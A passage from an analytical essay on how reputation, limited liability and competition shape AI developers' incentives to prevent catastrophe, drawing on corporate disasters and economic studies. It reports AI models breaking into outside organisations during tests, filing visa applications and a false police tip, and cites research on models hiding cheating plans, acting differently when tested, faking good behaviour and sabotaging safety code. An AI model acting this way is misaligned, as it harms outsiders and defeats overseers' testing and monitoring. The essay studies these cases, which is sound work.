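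A catastrophe as large as a pandemic would harm many customers of a developer with hundreds of millions of users, as well as people who don't use its products. But a user who cancelled a subscription would lose a useful product and be almost no safer from the next pandemic, because terrorists could still use the model. Many users might leave anyway out of anger or fear. The event studies provide little evidence of how many would, because they include no comparable event.

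### Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon

In large accidents outside AI, the harm, the company's ability to pay and its loss of value can differ. The table compares the three for four companies. For BP, the harm figure is the company's own estimate of its total bill.

| Company and year | Main victims | Harm | Value before | Harm ÷ value | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO, 2011 | Strangers | ¥15.4 trillion | ¥3.4 trillion | 4.5 | More than 90% |
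| BP, 2010 | Strangers | $61.6 billion | $189 billion | 0.33 | 55% at the lowest point |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Customers | At least $5.4 billion | $83 billion | 0.07 | 36%, then a full recovery |
| Cruise, 2023 | One pedestrian | About $10 million | $30 billion in 2021 | 0.0003 | Business closed |

In March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The plant belonged to TEPCO, the electricity company that serves Tokyo. In 2023, the Japanese government estimated the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion, including ¥8 trillion to dismantle the plant. The other ¥15.4 trillion, for compensation and cleaning up the surrounding land, was several times what TEPCO had been worth.

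Japanese law puts no limit on what a nuclear operator owes after an accident, so in theory TEPCO had to pay for all the damage, but it didn't have enough money. The government created a public body to fund the compensation, and in 2012 it put another ¥1 trillion into the company in return for a majority of the votes. TEPCO has to repay much of the compensation money over several decades. Existing shareholders' stake in the company shrank, but they kept their shares, which investors still trade. An owner who had foreseen both the accident and the rescue would have expected to lose almost all of their investment.

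TEPCO's value collapsed because investors expected enormous claims and because it had lost profitable reactors. Customers had almost no part in the collapse. TEPCO may have been one of the least trusted companies in Japan, but households around Tokyo could not choose another electricity supplier until 2016, and TEPCO raised their prices by about 8% in 2012.

The damage from BP's Deepwater Horizon accident was less than the company's value. In April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP suspended its dividend, sold assets worth tens of billions of dollars, and paid its bills as they came due. In 2016, it estimated the total cost at $61.6 billion before tax, or $44 billion after tax relief.

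The reputational penalty depends heavily on when one measures it. By late June 2010, with the well still leaking, BP's value had fallen by about $105 billion. Subtracting the eventual after-tax bill of $44 billion leaves a reputational penalty of $61 billion. By the end of the year, BP had stopped the leak and was worth about $51 billion less than before the spill, so the same subtraction leaves only $7 billion. Neither calculation adjusts for movements in the stock market or the price of oil, and investors in June probably feared a far larger bill than BP eventually paid.

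The December figure fits Karpoff and colleagues' finding that polluters' losses were close to their legal penalties. Some American drivers avoided BP's petrol stations for a while, but the company sold most of its oil and gas to buyers who cared about the price. The spill still cost BP's owners a lot, because American courts and regulators could identify the company at fault and BP had the money to pay.

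### CrowdStrike and Cruise

CrowdStrike's failure hurt its own customers. The company sells security software to large organisations, and on 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. The worldwide cost must have been higher.

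Within two weeks, CrowdStrike's shares fell from $343 to $218, cutting its value by about $30 billion. The Nasdaq index fell by about 6% over the same period, so the wider market explains perhaps $5 billion of that. The other $25 billion was more than four times the estimated harm to the largest American companies. CrowdStrike's contracts limited what most customers could claim, so investors presumably worried more about the company losing customers than about it paying damages.

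Most customers stayed. CrowdStrike reported keeping 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the quarter that ended in October, almost the same share as before the outage. Replacing security software on every computer in an airline is slow and risky, and customers may reasonably expect a company to be more careful after such an embarrassing failure. By November, CrowdStrike's shares were back above $343. The reputational penalty was large for investors who sold in August, but not for those who held their shares until the end of the year.

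If AI models become as hard to replace as security software, their developers may be able to keep customers after similar failures. Many businesses can currently switch between models fairly easily, which should make their threats to leave more credible.

A small harm can end a company's business, as it did at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Investors had valued Cruise at $30 billion in 2021. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries and reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

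Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, partly because, according to state officials, the company had not shown them the video of the car dragging her. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise also cut its valuation of its own shares by more than half. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

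The woman was not a Cruise customer, so Cruise looks like an exception to the finding that companies lose little when they harm strangers. But regulators took away its permission to operate, so passengers could not have kept riding even if they had wanted to. Cruise had also damaged its relationship with the officials whose trust it needed most. Chatbot developers generally do not need a permit that a state can suspend.

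Before the crash, Cruise had little revenue and was losing billions of dollars a year, so General Motors might have closed it eventually anyway. When General Motors did close it, the company cited the cost of expanding and growing competition. Alphabet's Waymo, a rival, kept expanding. The crash therefore cannot account for the whole loss, although it took Cruise off the road when it most needed to show progress.

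Investors and regulators did not punish these four companies in proportion to the harm. Cruise lost its whole business after injuring one person, while CrowdStrike recovered within months from an outage that cost its customers billions. TEPCO's owners lost nearly everything, but the Japanese public still had to pay for most of the harm.

### Few event studies of AI incidents

Researchers have had little opportunity to run event studies on the leading AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when most of their incidents happened. Alphabet is publicly traded, but its advertising business is so large that an AI failure may barely move its share price.

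In February 2023, an advertisement for Alphabet's chatbot Bard included a false claim about a space telescope. The error hurt nobody, but Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% in a day, which took about $100 billion off its value. The fall came the day after Microsoft presented an AI search engine to compete with Google's, and investors were already wondering whether Google had fallen behind. An event study would correctly find a large abnormal return, but that return would not measure how much value a company loses when it harms people.

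Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 will make such studies easier. A researcher who wanted 260 days of earlier prices, the period Armour and colleagues used, would have to wait until about December 2027. A shorter period would also work but would give a less reliable estimate of how Anthropic's shares normally move with the market.

For earlier incidents, the best available evidence is a comparison of developers' usage, revenue and valuations before and after the incident. This is much weaker than an event study, because months can pass between two valuations and almost everything about an AI company can change in that time.

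### Grok and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Elon Musk valued xAI and his social network X at a combined $113 billion when he merged them in March 2025. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler. Around the end of the year, users had Grok alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to undress them, and the images spread on X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British regulators opened an investigation.

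On 6 January 2026, while the outcry was still growing, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Its reported valuation was about $230 billion, roughly twice what it had been the previous March. Apptopia, which tracks app use, estimated that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Most of the women and children in the photographs were not xAI's customers, and some of its customers wanted what Grok was doing.

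Investors had probably agreed on the terms of the funding round before the worst of the coverage, so the round does not show how they reacted. SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion in February, but that price does not show investors' reaction either, because Musk controlled both companies. The safest conclusion is that neither scandal stopped xAI from growing or raising money.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some of them over other suicides. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users in August and 800 million in October. Its valuation rose from $300 billion in March to $500 billion in an October share sale, and rose further in later share sales.

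The reaction was smaller than Armour and colleagues' results might suggest for harm to customers. This may be because most of ChatGPT's users probably did not think that a conversation with it would endanger their own lives, whereas a customer who learns that a bank has sold unsuitable pensions may worry about their own. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the first lawsuit, so the publicity may have affected its conduct without visibly reducing its growth. The company may also have wanted to limit the damages it could face in later cases.

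### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four AI hacking incidents within a few months of its share sale. In July, it announced that its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The National's *Anthropic says Claude AI breached three organisations during cyber tests* (2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first review had missed, as KSL News' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports.

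*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, told the government about them in October and published its own report on 9 October.

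All the known victims were outsiders. A business that used Claude to write software had no particular reason to think its own work was at risk, although it might have wondered what else Anthropic's models could do without permission.

Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast before any of this became public. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an expected $10.9 billion in the second. Revenue for the third quarter, which ended in September, was $16.95 billion, 1,127% more than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the growth over the previous quarter at 45%. That was considerably slower than in the second quarter, when sales more than doubled.

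Mowshowitz gives reasons for the slowdown other than the incidents. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's newest one was impressive, and some businesses were concerned about how long Anthropic would keep their data. Demand may also be lower in the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss because its costs had risen. The October disclosure came after the quarter had ended, so it could not have affected any of these figures.

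A moderate reputational loss would be almost impossible to see in such numbers. Suppose the July and September disclosures had cost Anthropic 5% of its third-quarter revenue, or almost $900 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 53% instead of 45%. Nobody could have predicted growth accurately enough to notice the difference.

Anthropic's valuation also rose, from $965 billion before the incidents, according to the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026), to about $1.5 trillion in the November share sale, including perhaps $100 billion in new cash from the sale itself. Buyers knew about the incidents and had seen the prospectus, in which Anthropic warned about AI systems acting on their own (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks*, 2026). They may have thought the incidents revealed little about future profits, or they may have marked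 the company down for them and still valued it at $1.5 trillion because its sales had grown so much.

Other bad news came out between the October disclosure and the share sale. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) describes how outside researchers' agents reportedly got into the company's business systems through another firm's software. The third-quarter results followed a few days later. Prediction markets on Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when the first revenue figures came out, according to Mowshowitz. Prices in those markets in the hours after the 9 October disclosure would be a better guide to what the disclosure cost the company than the November share price, which reflects everything that happened in between.

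None of these AI incidents was a catastrophe. The State Department did not process the visa applications, and the suicides, terrible as they were, did far less harm than disasters whose damage could exceed a developer's value. The incidents are therefore not evidence that customers would stay after an AI system killed a hundred thousand people, but they do give some idea of how customers and investors treat early warnings. In a fast-growing market, any losses Anthropic suffered from four break-ins at outside organisations and a batch of fraudulent visa applications were too small to see in its revenue or valuation.

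### Costs that do not come from customers

OpenAI's incident may have hurt the company more by delaying its work than by reducing its sales. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote that OpenAI had isolated the research model involved and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. The office asked whether Anthropic would do the same. Such a delay could be expensive for a company in a close race, but it would not show up as customers leaving.

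In response to Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's AI task force told all AI companies that they must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. Cruise, by comparison, lost its permits within a month of its crash.

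Legal penalties made up for the weakness of reputational penalties for polluters, but AI developers cannot yet be sure what courts would make them pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that senior figures in the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, but that there are few precedents for deciding who must pay when an AI agent causes harm. Both the developer and the customer who instructs the model shape its behavior. Until courts settle how to divide the blame, a developer whose model harms strangers may face little pressure from its customers and uncertain legal costs.

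## Whether limited losses lead companies to take more risk

In theory, limited liability reduces the financial incentive to take precautions. To find out whether managers act on this, economists have looked for natural experiments, in which a change in the law alters how much some owners can lose but not how much others can.

### Lowering what owners can lose

The American Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of a polluted site pay to clean it up. The worst sites cost $43 million each on average, which can bankrupt a subsidiary. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent company had to pay the rest. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it merely could have, while others did so only in unusual cases such as fraud. In 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, and a parent was then normally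 liable only if it had run the polluting plant itself. The ruling protected parents of plants in states where the broader tests had applied, and changed little for the others.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies. It compared each plant with others that had the same parent and others that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the rest. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants with no parent company, which the ruling could not have affected, showed no increase.

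Akey and Appel found that plants made 15% to 17% fewer of the equipment and process changes that reduce pollution. They found no clear change in output or employment, so extra production does not seem to explain the extra waste.

The effect of limited liability should depend on the subsidiary's size. Suppose a subsidiary worth $10 million has a 10% chance of causing a $43 million clean-up, and $1 million of new equipment would halve that chance. If the parent must pay whatever the subsidiary cannot, the equipment saves the parent $2.15 million on average, so the parent buys it. If the parent can lose only the subsidiary, the equipment saves it an average of $500,000, which is less than the equipment's price, so the parent doesn't buy it. With a subsidiary worth $100 million, the equipment saves the parent $2.15 million on average under either rule, because the subsidiary could pay for the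 clean-up itself.

The data fit this pattern. The increase in pollution came from subsidiaries with below-average records of paying their suppliers on time, and it was about three times as large where the parent was closer to financial distress. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because, once the sample was split, the plants that gained protection differed in other ways from those that did not. Investors seem to have understood that the case could benefit parent companies, since those with many affected plants gained roughly 1% in value in the days after the Supreme Court heard it.

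*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bank managers had their own property at risk. During the nineteenth century, states passed laws that kept a wife's property out of reach of her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after his state's law had less to lose than one who married before it. Banks whose managers had married after a law borrowed more relative to their own capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

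Managers of large modern companies rarely risk losing their own homes, so how they respond to a change in shareholders' losses depends partly on how the company pays them. After *Bestfoods*, pollution rose mainly at companies whose executives' pay increased when the share price became more volatile. Stock options become more valuable with volatility because the holder gains when the price rises but loses nothing more once it falls below a certain level.

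### Making companies pay more

Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2001 requiring all oil and gas producers to buy a bond or similar cover for environmental damage they might fail to pay for. Previously, a small producer could avoid paying by abandoning its wells and going bankrupt. The requirement took effect over twelve months from March 2002, as each company renewed its operating licence. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small companies' environmental records improved substantially and that most of the production they gave up went to larger companies with better records.

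The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Among producers active since before 1997, 28.3% of the smallest fifth left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. About 7% of the largest fifth left in each of those two years.

Companies that leave the industry sometimes abandon "orphan" wells, which the state then has to seal. Boomhower found that the number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest four-fifths of companies. Small companies' violations of water-protection rules fell by 33%, while their oil and gas output fell by only about 5%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

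The blowout figure is the least certain, because it comes from statewide totals and something else might have made drilling safer at the same time. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated a fall of 51%.

These improvements came about at least partly because some companies took more care and the requirement removed some of the worst ones. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, and the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. The Texas results therefore show the effect of making companies arrange cover in advance with an insurer that can turn them away, but not how much safer each company would have become if its owners had simply had more to lose.

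American courts used to let bankrupt companies shed many clean-up obligations along with their other debts. A 2008 court decision about a company called Apex Oil made some of those obligations survive bankruptcy, which left less money for creditors. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, found that lenders then charged higher interest to companies that released the chemicals covered by the ruling and were close to bankruptcy. Those companies also reduced their pollution. The owners of a company close to bankruptcy may have almost nothing left to lose, but its lenders can still lose money, and they can press the company to be careful.

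### Moving the hazard to a smaller company

A rich company can also avoid liability by letting a poorer one take on the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in American industries where workers handled substances that might make them ill decades later. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small companies in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This is weaker evidence than the Texas study because industries differ in many ways besides how dangerous they are, and some may have gained small companies for other reasons.

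Old oil wells show why such transfers are profitable. Suppose a well will earn another $50,000 and then cost $100,000 to seal. A company that expects to pay for the sealing would avoid a $50,000 loss by giving the well to a company that expects to be bankrupt by then. The second company would gain the $50,000 in earnings, and the public would pay the $100,000 to seal the well.

Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found a pattern like this across the United States. Wells that earned little were especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenues. Transferred wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their new owners were less likely to seal them. The 2001 law evidently did not solve the problem for good. By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well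 count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* (2026). A campaigner quoted there blames sales of old wells to ever smaller companies.

An AI developer could do something similar by licensing its model to a start-up that sells a risky product the developer would not want to sell under its own name. The developer would earn fees, and victims might be able to claim only the start-up's few assets. But a court might hold the developer responsible too, and outsiders would probably know whose model it was.

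### Banks with more to lose

If owners become less careful when they have less at stake, they should become more careful when they have more. Most of the evidence for this comes from banks.

Deposit insurance gives a bank's owners a protection similar to limited liability. Depositors who know that the government will repay them have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money. The owners keep the profit if the bank's risky loans succeed, while the insurer bears much of the loss if the loans fail. The United States has insured bank deposits since the 1930s, but failures among insured banks became common only in the 1980s.

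Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that growing competition explained when US banks began to take more risk. Regulation had long protected banks from rivals, which made a banking licence valuable, and a bank that failed would lose its licence. Economists call the value of the future profits from a licence its franchise value. As states and the federal government removed the restrictions on competition, licences became less valuable and owners had less reason to protect them. Keeley found that banks with a high market value relative to the recorded value of their assets held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that well-informed lenders considered them safer. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) found in *Banks with Something to Lose* that banks with higher franchise value held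 more capital and took less risk in their lending and investments.

A well-managed bank may be both valuable and safe, so we cannot tell from comparing banks whether one causes the other. Keeley's account of deregulation helps because individual managers did not choose deregulation.

Both the banking and the pollution results fit the formula min(H, V), in which a company's loss is the smaller of the harm it causes, H, and its own value, V. As long as H is larger than V, owners are more careful when V is higher. *Bestfoods* lowered V by leaving only the subsidiary's wealth at risk and not the parent's, while restrictions on competition raised V by making a banking licence more valuable. Once a company is worth more than the harm, though, extra value gives it no more reason to prevent that harm. This may be why the large Texas drillers, which could already pay for their damage, barely changed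 their behaviour when the law changed.

An AI developer worth $1.75 trillion would pay up to $8.75 billion to halve a 1% yearly risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If its value rose to $2.2 trillion, it would pay up to $11 billion. The banking evidence gives some reason to expect managers to respond to such a change.

A valuable company can also take larger risks, because investors and lenders will provide more money. Many highly profitable banks bought large amounts of risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. *Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2020) explains this with a model in which a profitable main business lets a bank borrow more and put the money into risky side activities. An AI developer with a high share price can likewise raise money for larger systems, which may be more dangerous. The extra caution that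 comes from having more to lose would then have to offset a larger risk.

### Gambling when failure is close

A company's owners have the least to lose when it is about to fail. Suppose a developer has assets worth $100 billion and owes lenders $95 billion, so its shareholders' stake is worth $5 billion. It could release a new system before finishing its safety tests, with an even chance of gaining $30 billion or losing $50 billion. The release would cost the company $10 billion on average. But the shareholders would end up with $35 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $17.5 billion, so they would want to go ahead. If the company had no debts, its shareholders would bear the whole $50 billion loss and would refuse.

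Even if the failed release also did $1 trillion of harm to strangers, the indebted company's shareholders would make the same choice, because they would already have lost everything.

American savings and loan associations took more risk in the 1980s when their own losses were limited. They had lent money for decades at fixed rates, and when interest rates rose, many owed more than their loans were worth. Regulators allowed hundreds of them to stay open, and some put insured deposits into speculative property. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

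Akey and Appel cite studies that found companies in trouble taking less risk, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Gilje (2016) showed that oil companies moved away from risky exploratory drilling as they came closer to financial distress. Gormley and Matsa (2011) studied companies that had exposed their workers to substances later found to cause cancer. Under the threat of a large new liability, these companies tended to buy unrelated businesses with steady incomes. Managers who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may want to avoid one even when shareholders would prefer to take the risk, and lenders often limit risky spending in their contracts.

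How careful a company is also depends on what is most likely to ruin it. In a model by Evans and Gilpatric (2017), which Trout describes, owners who lose their company also lose its future profits. If an accident is the most likely cause of failure, they may take even more care than a company that could pay for any accident. If poor sales are more likely to ruin the company, spending on safety makes failure more likely, and the owners take less care than they would if the limit on their losses were the only influence. The model's main results assume that profits cluster around a single typical level. If a company instead depends on one big product that could succeed or fail, it won't necessarily become steadily more careful as it gets richer.

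### How far this carries over to AI developers

Most of the Texas companies that changed their behaviour were very small. Four-fifths of the state's producers had revenues below about $1.05 million a year, while Anthropic took in more than $16 billion in a single quarter. For harms they could pay for, such as another NotPetya, it is reasonable to expect the largest AI developers to behave like the large drillers, which hardly reacted.

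If a harm is large enough, a trillion-dollar company may be as unable to pay for it as a small driller is to pay for sealing its wells. A Texas producer in the middle fifth had revenues of roughly $86,000 to $251,000 a year. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so sealing ten wells could easily cost more than such a producer was worth. Similarly, a $1.75 trillion developer could not pay for $10 trillion of harm done by its system. The *Bestfoods* results also show that large companies can respond to limits on their losses, since the effect was strongest at plants with publicly traded parents.

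Trout had treated companies' inability to pay large liabilities as the AI industry's main distortion, but he came to doubt that it was the most important problem. He considered a $20 billion liability, about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 he concluded that established technology companies could pay it, while many AI start-ups could not. To his surprise, though, he did not expect Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI to act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

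His intuition is consistent with the formula. If a rule added $20 billion to what the owners of a $1.75 trillion company could lose, the amount they would pay to halve the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe would rise from $8.75 billion a year to about $8.85 billion, a difference few chief executives would notice. A rule that exposed the owners to the full $10 trillion loss would raise the amount to $50 billion a year, but nobody has observed how managers respond to a change that large.

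Competition may matter more, because what a developer could lose to its rivals grows with its value. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% but delay the developer's next model, raising the yearly chance that a rival drives it out of business from 5% to 6%. On average, the owners would gain 0.5% of the company's value and lose 1% of it. If the company were worth twice as much, both amounts would double, and it would still skip the precaution. Higher values made banks more careful when regulation protected them from rivals, but AI developers have no such protection.

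The hazards in these studies were also familiar. Factory managers knew how many pounds of waste they buried, drillers knew that every well would eventually need sealing, and both could look up what others had paid. AI company managers have to guess the probability of something that has never happened. Trout notes that people tend either to treat very small probabilities as zero or to exaggerate them greatly. Managers who treat the risk as zero will not become more careful if their company has more to lose, while those who exaggerate it may take plenty of care even though their company's losses are limited.

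The evidence that limited losses lead companies to take more risk is stronger than the evidence on how much more they take. Owners who could lose less took more risk in factories and in banks, more than a century apart, so it would be surprising if AI developers were entirely unaffected. But the estimates range from a 5% rise in pollution to a 76% fall in abandoned wells, and they measure different changes in different industries. We cannot use them to estimate how much more risk a developer takes because it cannot pay for a catastrophe.

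### A model of AI developers with limited liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models developers who choose how novel to make an algorithm. A more novel algorithm can be more useful, but its effects on other people are harder to predict. Testing can reveal some of these effects before a full release. Without regulation, developers in the model ignore harm to others and make their algorithms too novel.

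Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing alone produces the best outcome for society. But if testing is cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability for harm comes close, even when developers have limited liability. Testing stops some of the worst algorithms before release, so the limit on what developers can pay matters less often.

A simplified example shows that whether a release benefits society can depend on how well tests detect dangerous systems. Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a novel system instead of a familiar one, and that this profit is also a gain to society. There is a 1% chance that the novel system would do $10 trillion of harm. If the developer releases it without tests, society loses $80 billion on average. The owners still gain $2.5 billion on average, because they can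 lose no more than the company's value, which makes their expected loss $17.5 billion. If tests catch nine in ten dangerous systems, the expected harm falls to $10 billion, and both society and the owners gain from the release. If tests catch only half, society loses $30 billion on average while the owners gain about $11 billion.

The favourable result therefore requires tests that are both cheap and able to find most of the dangerous systems. Some current models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a developer could meet a testing requirement and still release a system capable of causing more harm than the developer could pay for.

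## Reasons a developer might guard against catastrophe anyway

In the calculations so far, a developer pays to prevent a catastrophe only because its owners would otherwise lose the company. But the same safety work may also prevent everyday failures, which customers do punish. The people in charge may also fear dying in a catastrophe themselves or care about the strangers it would kill, and limited liability does not cap either concern.

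### Safety work that customers pay for

In the main example, the company turns down a precaution that costs $20 billion a year and halves its 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe, because the lower risk is worth only $8.75 billion to its owners. Suppose the company also has a 50% yearly chance of a visible failure, such as a coding agent that deletes customers' data, which would cost it $50 billion in lost business. If the same precaution halves that chance too, it saves the owners another $12.5 billion, which brings its value to them to $21.25 billion, and the company buys it.

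A developer has to protect its model weights from competitors who would like to copy them, and the same protection helps keep out terrorists and foreign armies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Much of that work would make commercial sense even if nobody could use a stolen model to hurt anyone.

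Other precautions do nothing for customers or even annoy them. A filter on questions about dangerous viruses may stop a terrorist, but it will also block some biology students, who may then switch to a model with a looser filter.

### Visible faults and hidden ones

A company that can spend its safety budget on preventing either kind of failure may neglect the one that customers cannot see. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When people divide their time among several tasks, a bigger reward for one can draw effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. A fixed salary can then work better than a bonus.

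Suppose the company has $10 billion worth of skilled staff and computing power for safety each year and cannot easily get more. Each $5 billion it spends on visible faults halves the chance of a visible failure, and each $5 billion on hidden faults halves the chance of a catastrophe. A visible failure does $50 billion of harm to customers, who respond by withdrawing the same amount of business. The table shows how the owners would divide the budget, how they would divide it if customers reacted twice as strongly, and which division would be best for society.

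| | Spent on visible faults | Spent on hidden faults | Yearly chance of a visible failure | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' choice | $6.3 billion | $3.7 billion | 21% | 0.60% |
| Owners' choice if customers react twice as strongly | $8.8 billion | $1.2 billion | 15% | 0.85% |
| Best for society | nothing | $10 billion | 50% | 0.25% |

The owners spend most of the budget on visible faults, although society would do best if they spent all of it on hidden ones. When customers react more strongly to visible failures, the added reputational pressure leads the owners to move even more of the budget to those faults, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

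The result changes if work on visible faults also reduces hidden ones. Suppose a dollar spent on visible faults does half as much against hidden faults as a dollar spent directly on hidden faults. The owners would then spend the whole $10 billion on visible faults, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 0.5%, lower than the 0.60% in the table. The case for relying on ordinary reputation therefore depends heavily on how much work on visible faults also reduces hidden ones.

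Holmström and Milgrom also suggest assigning easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could set up a team that works only on hidden faults and is not judged by sales or complaints. That would stop urgent customer problems from taking up the team's time, but the owners would still have to want to pay for the team.

### Whether fixing one kind of fault fixes the other

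Some experiments suggest that a model's good and bad habits tend to occur together. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. Later that year, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could reverse this effect. If a model's faults share a cause, a developer that removes an embarrassing fault may also remove a dangerous one.

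Some training hides a fault without removing it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

In a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on coding tests of the kind the company uses in real training. The model also began to fake good behaviour and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked much better, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable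 in that setting, which stopped the cheating from leading to other kinds of misbehaviour.

These results suggest that the overlap is large when a developer fixes the cause of a fault and small when it fixes only the behaviour that people complain about. Customers cannot easily tell which it has done, so if the chatbot behaves well in chats, the developer's reputation is the same either way. Fixing only the behaviour may also be cheaper.

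### What founders and staff have to lose

A founder may want to guard against a catastrophe that could kill them, because limited liability does not protect them from death. Suppose a founder owns 2% of the $1.75 trillion company, a stake worth $35 billion. The founder's share of the $20 billion precaution is $400 million a year, and the protection it gives the stake is worth $175 million a year. If a catastrophe would kill the founder, the precaution also lowers their yearly chance of dying by half a percentage point. The founder should favour the precaution if that reduction is worth at least the remaining $225 million a year to them, which means valuing their own life at $45 billion or more. That is thousands of times the $13.7 million that American officials use to value a life, but a person with $35 billion has few better uses for the money than staying alive.

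Self-preservation gives developers a reason to guard against only the very worst catastrophes. If an engineered disease killed a million people at random worldwide, a founder's chance of being among them would be about 1 in 8,000. Such a disaster would do far more harm than any developer could pay for, but the people running the company would have little reason to fear for their own lives.

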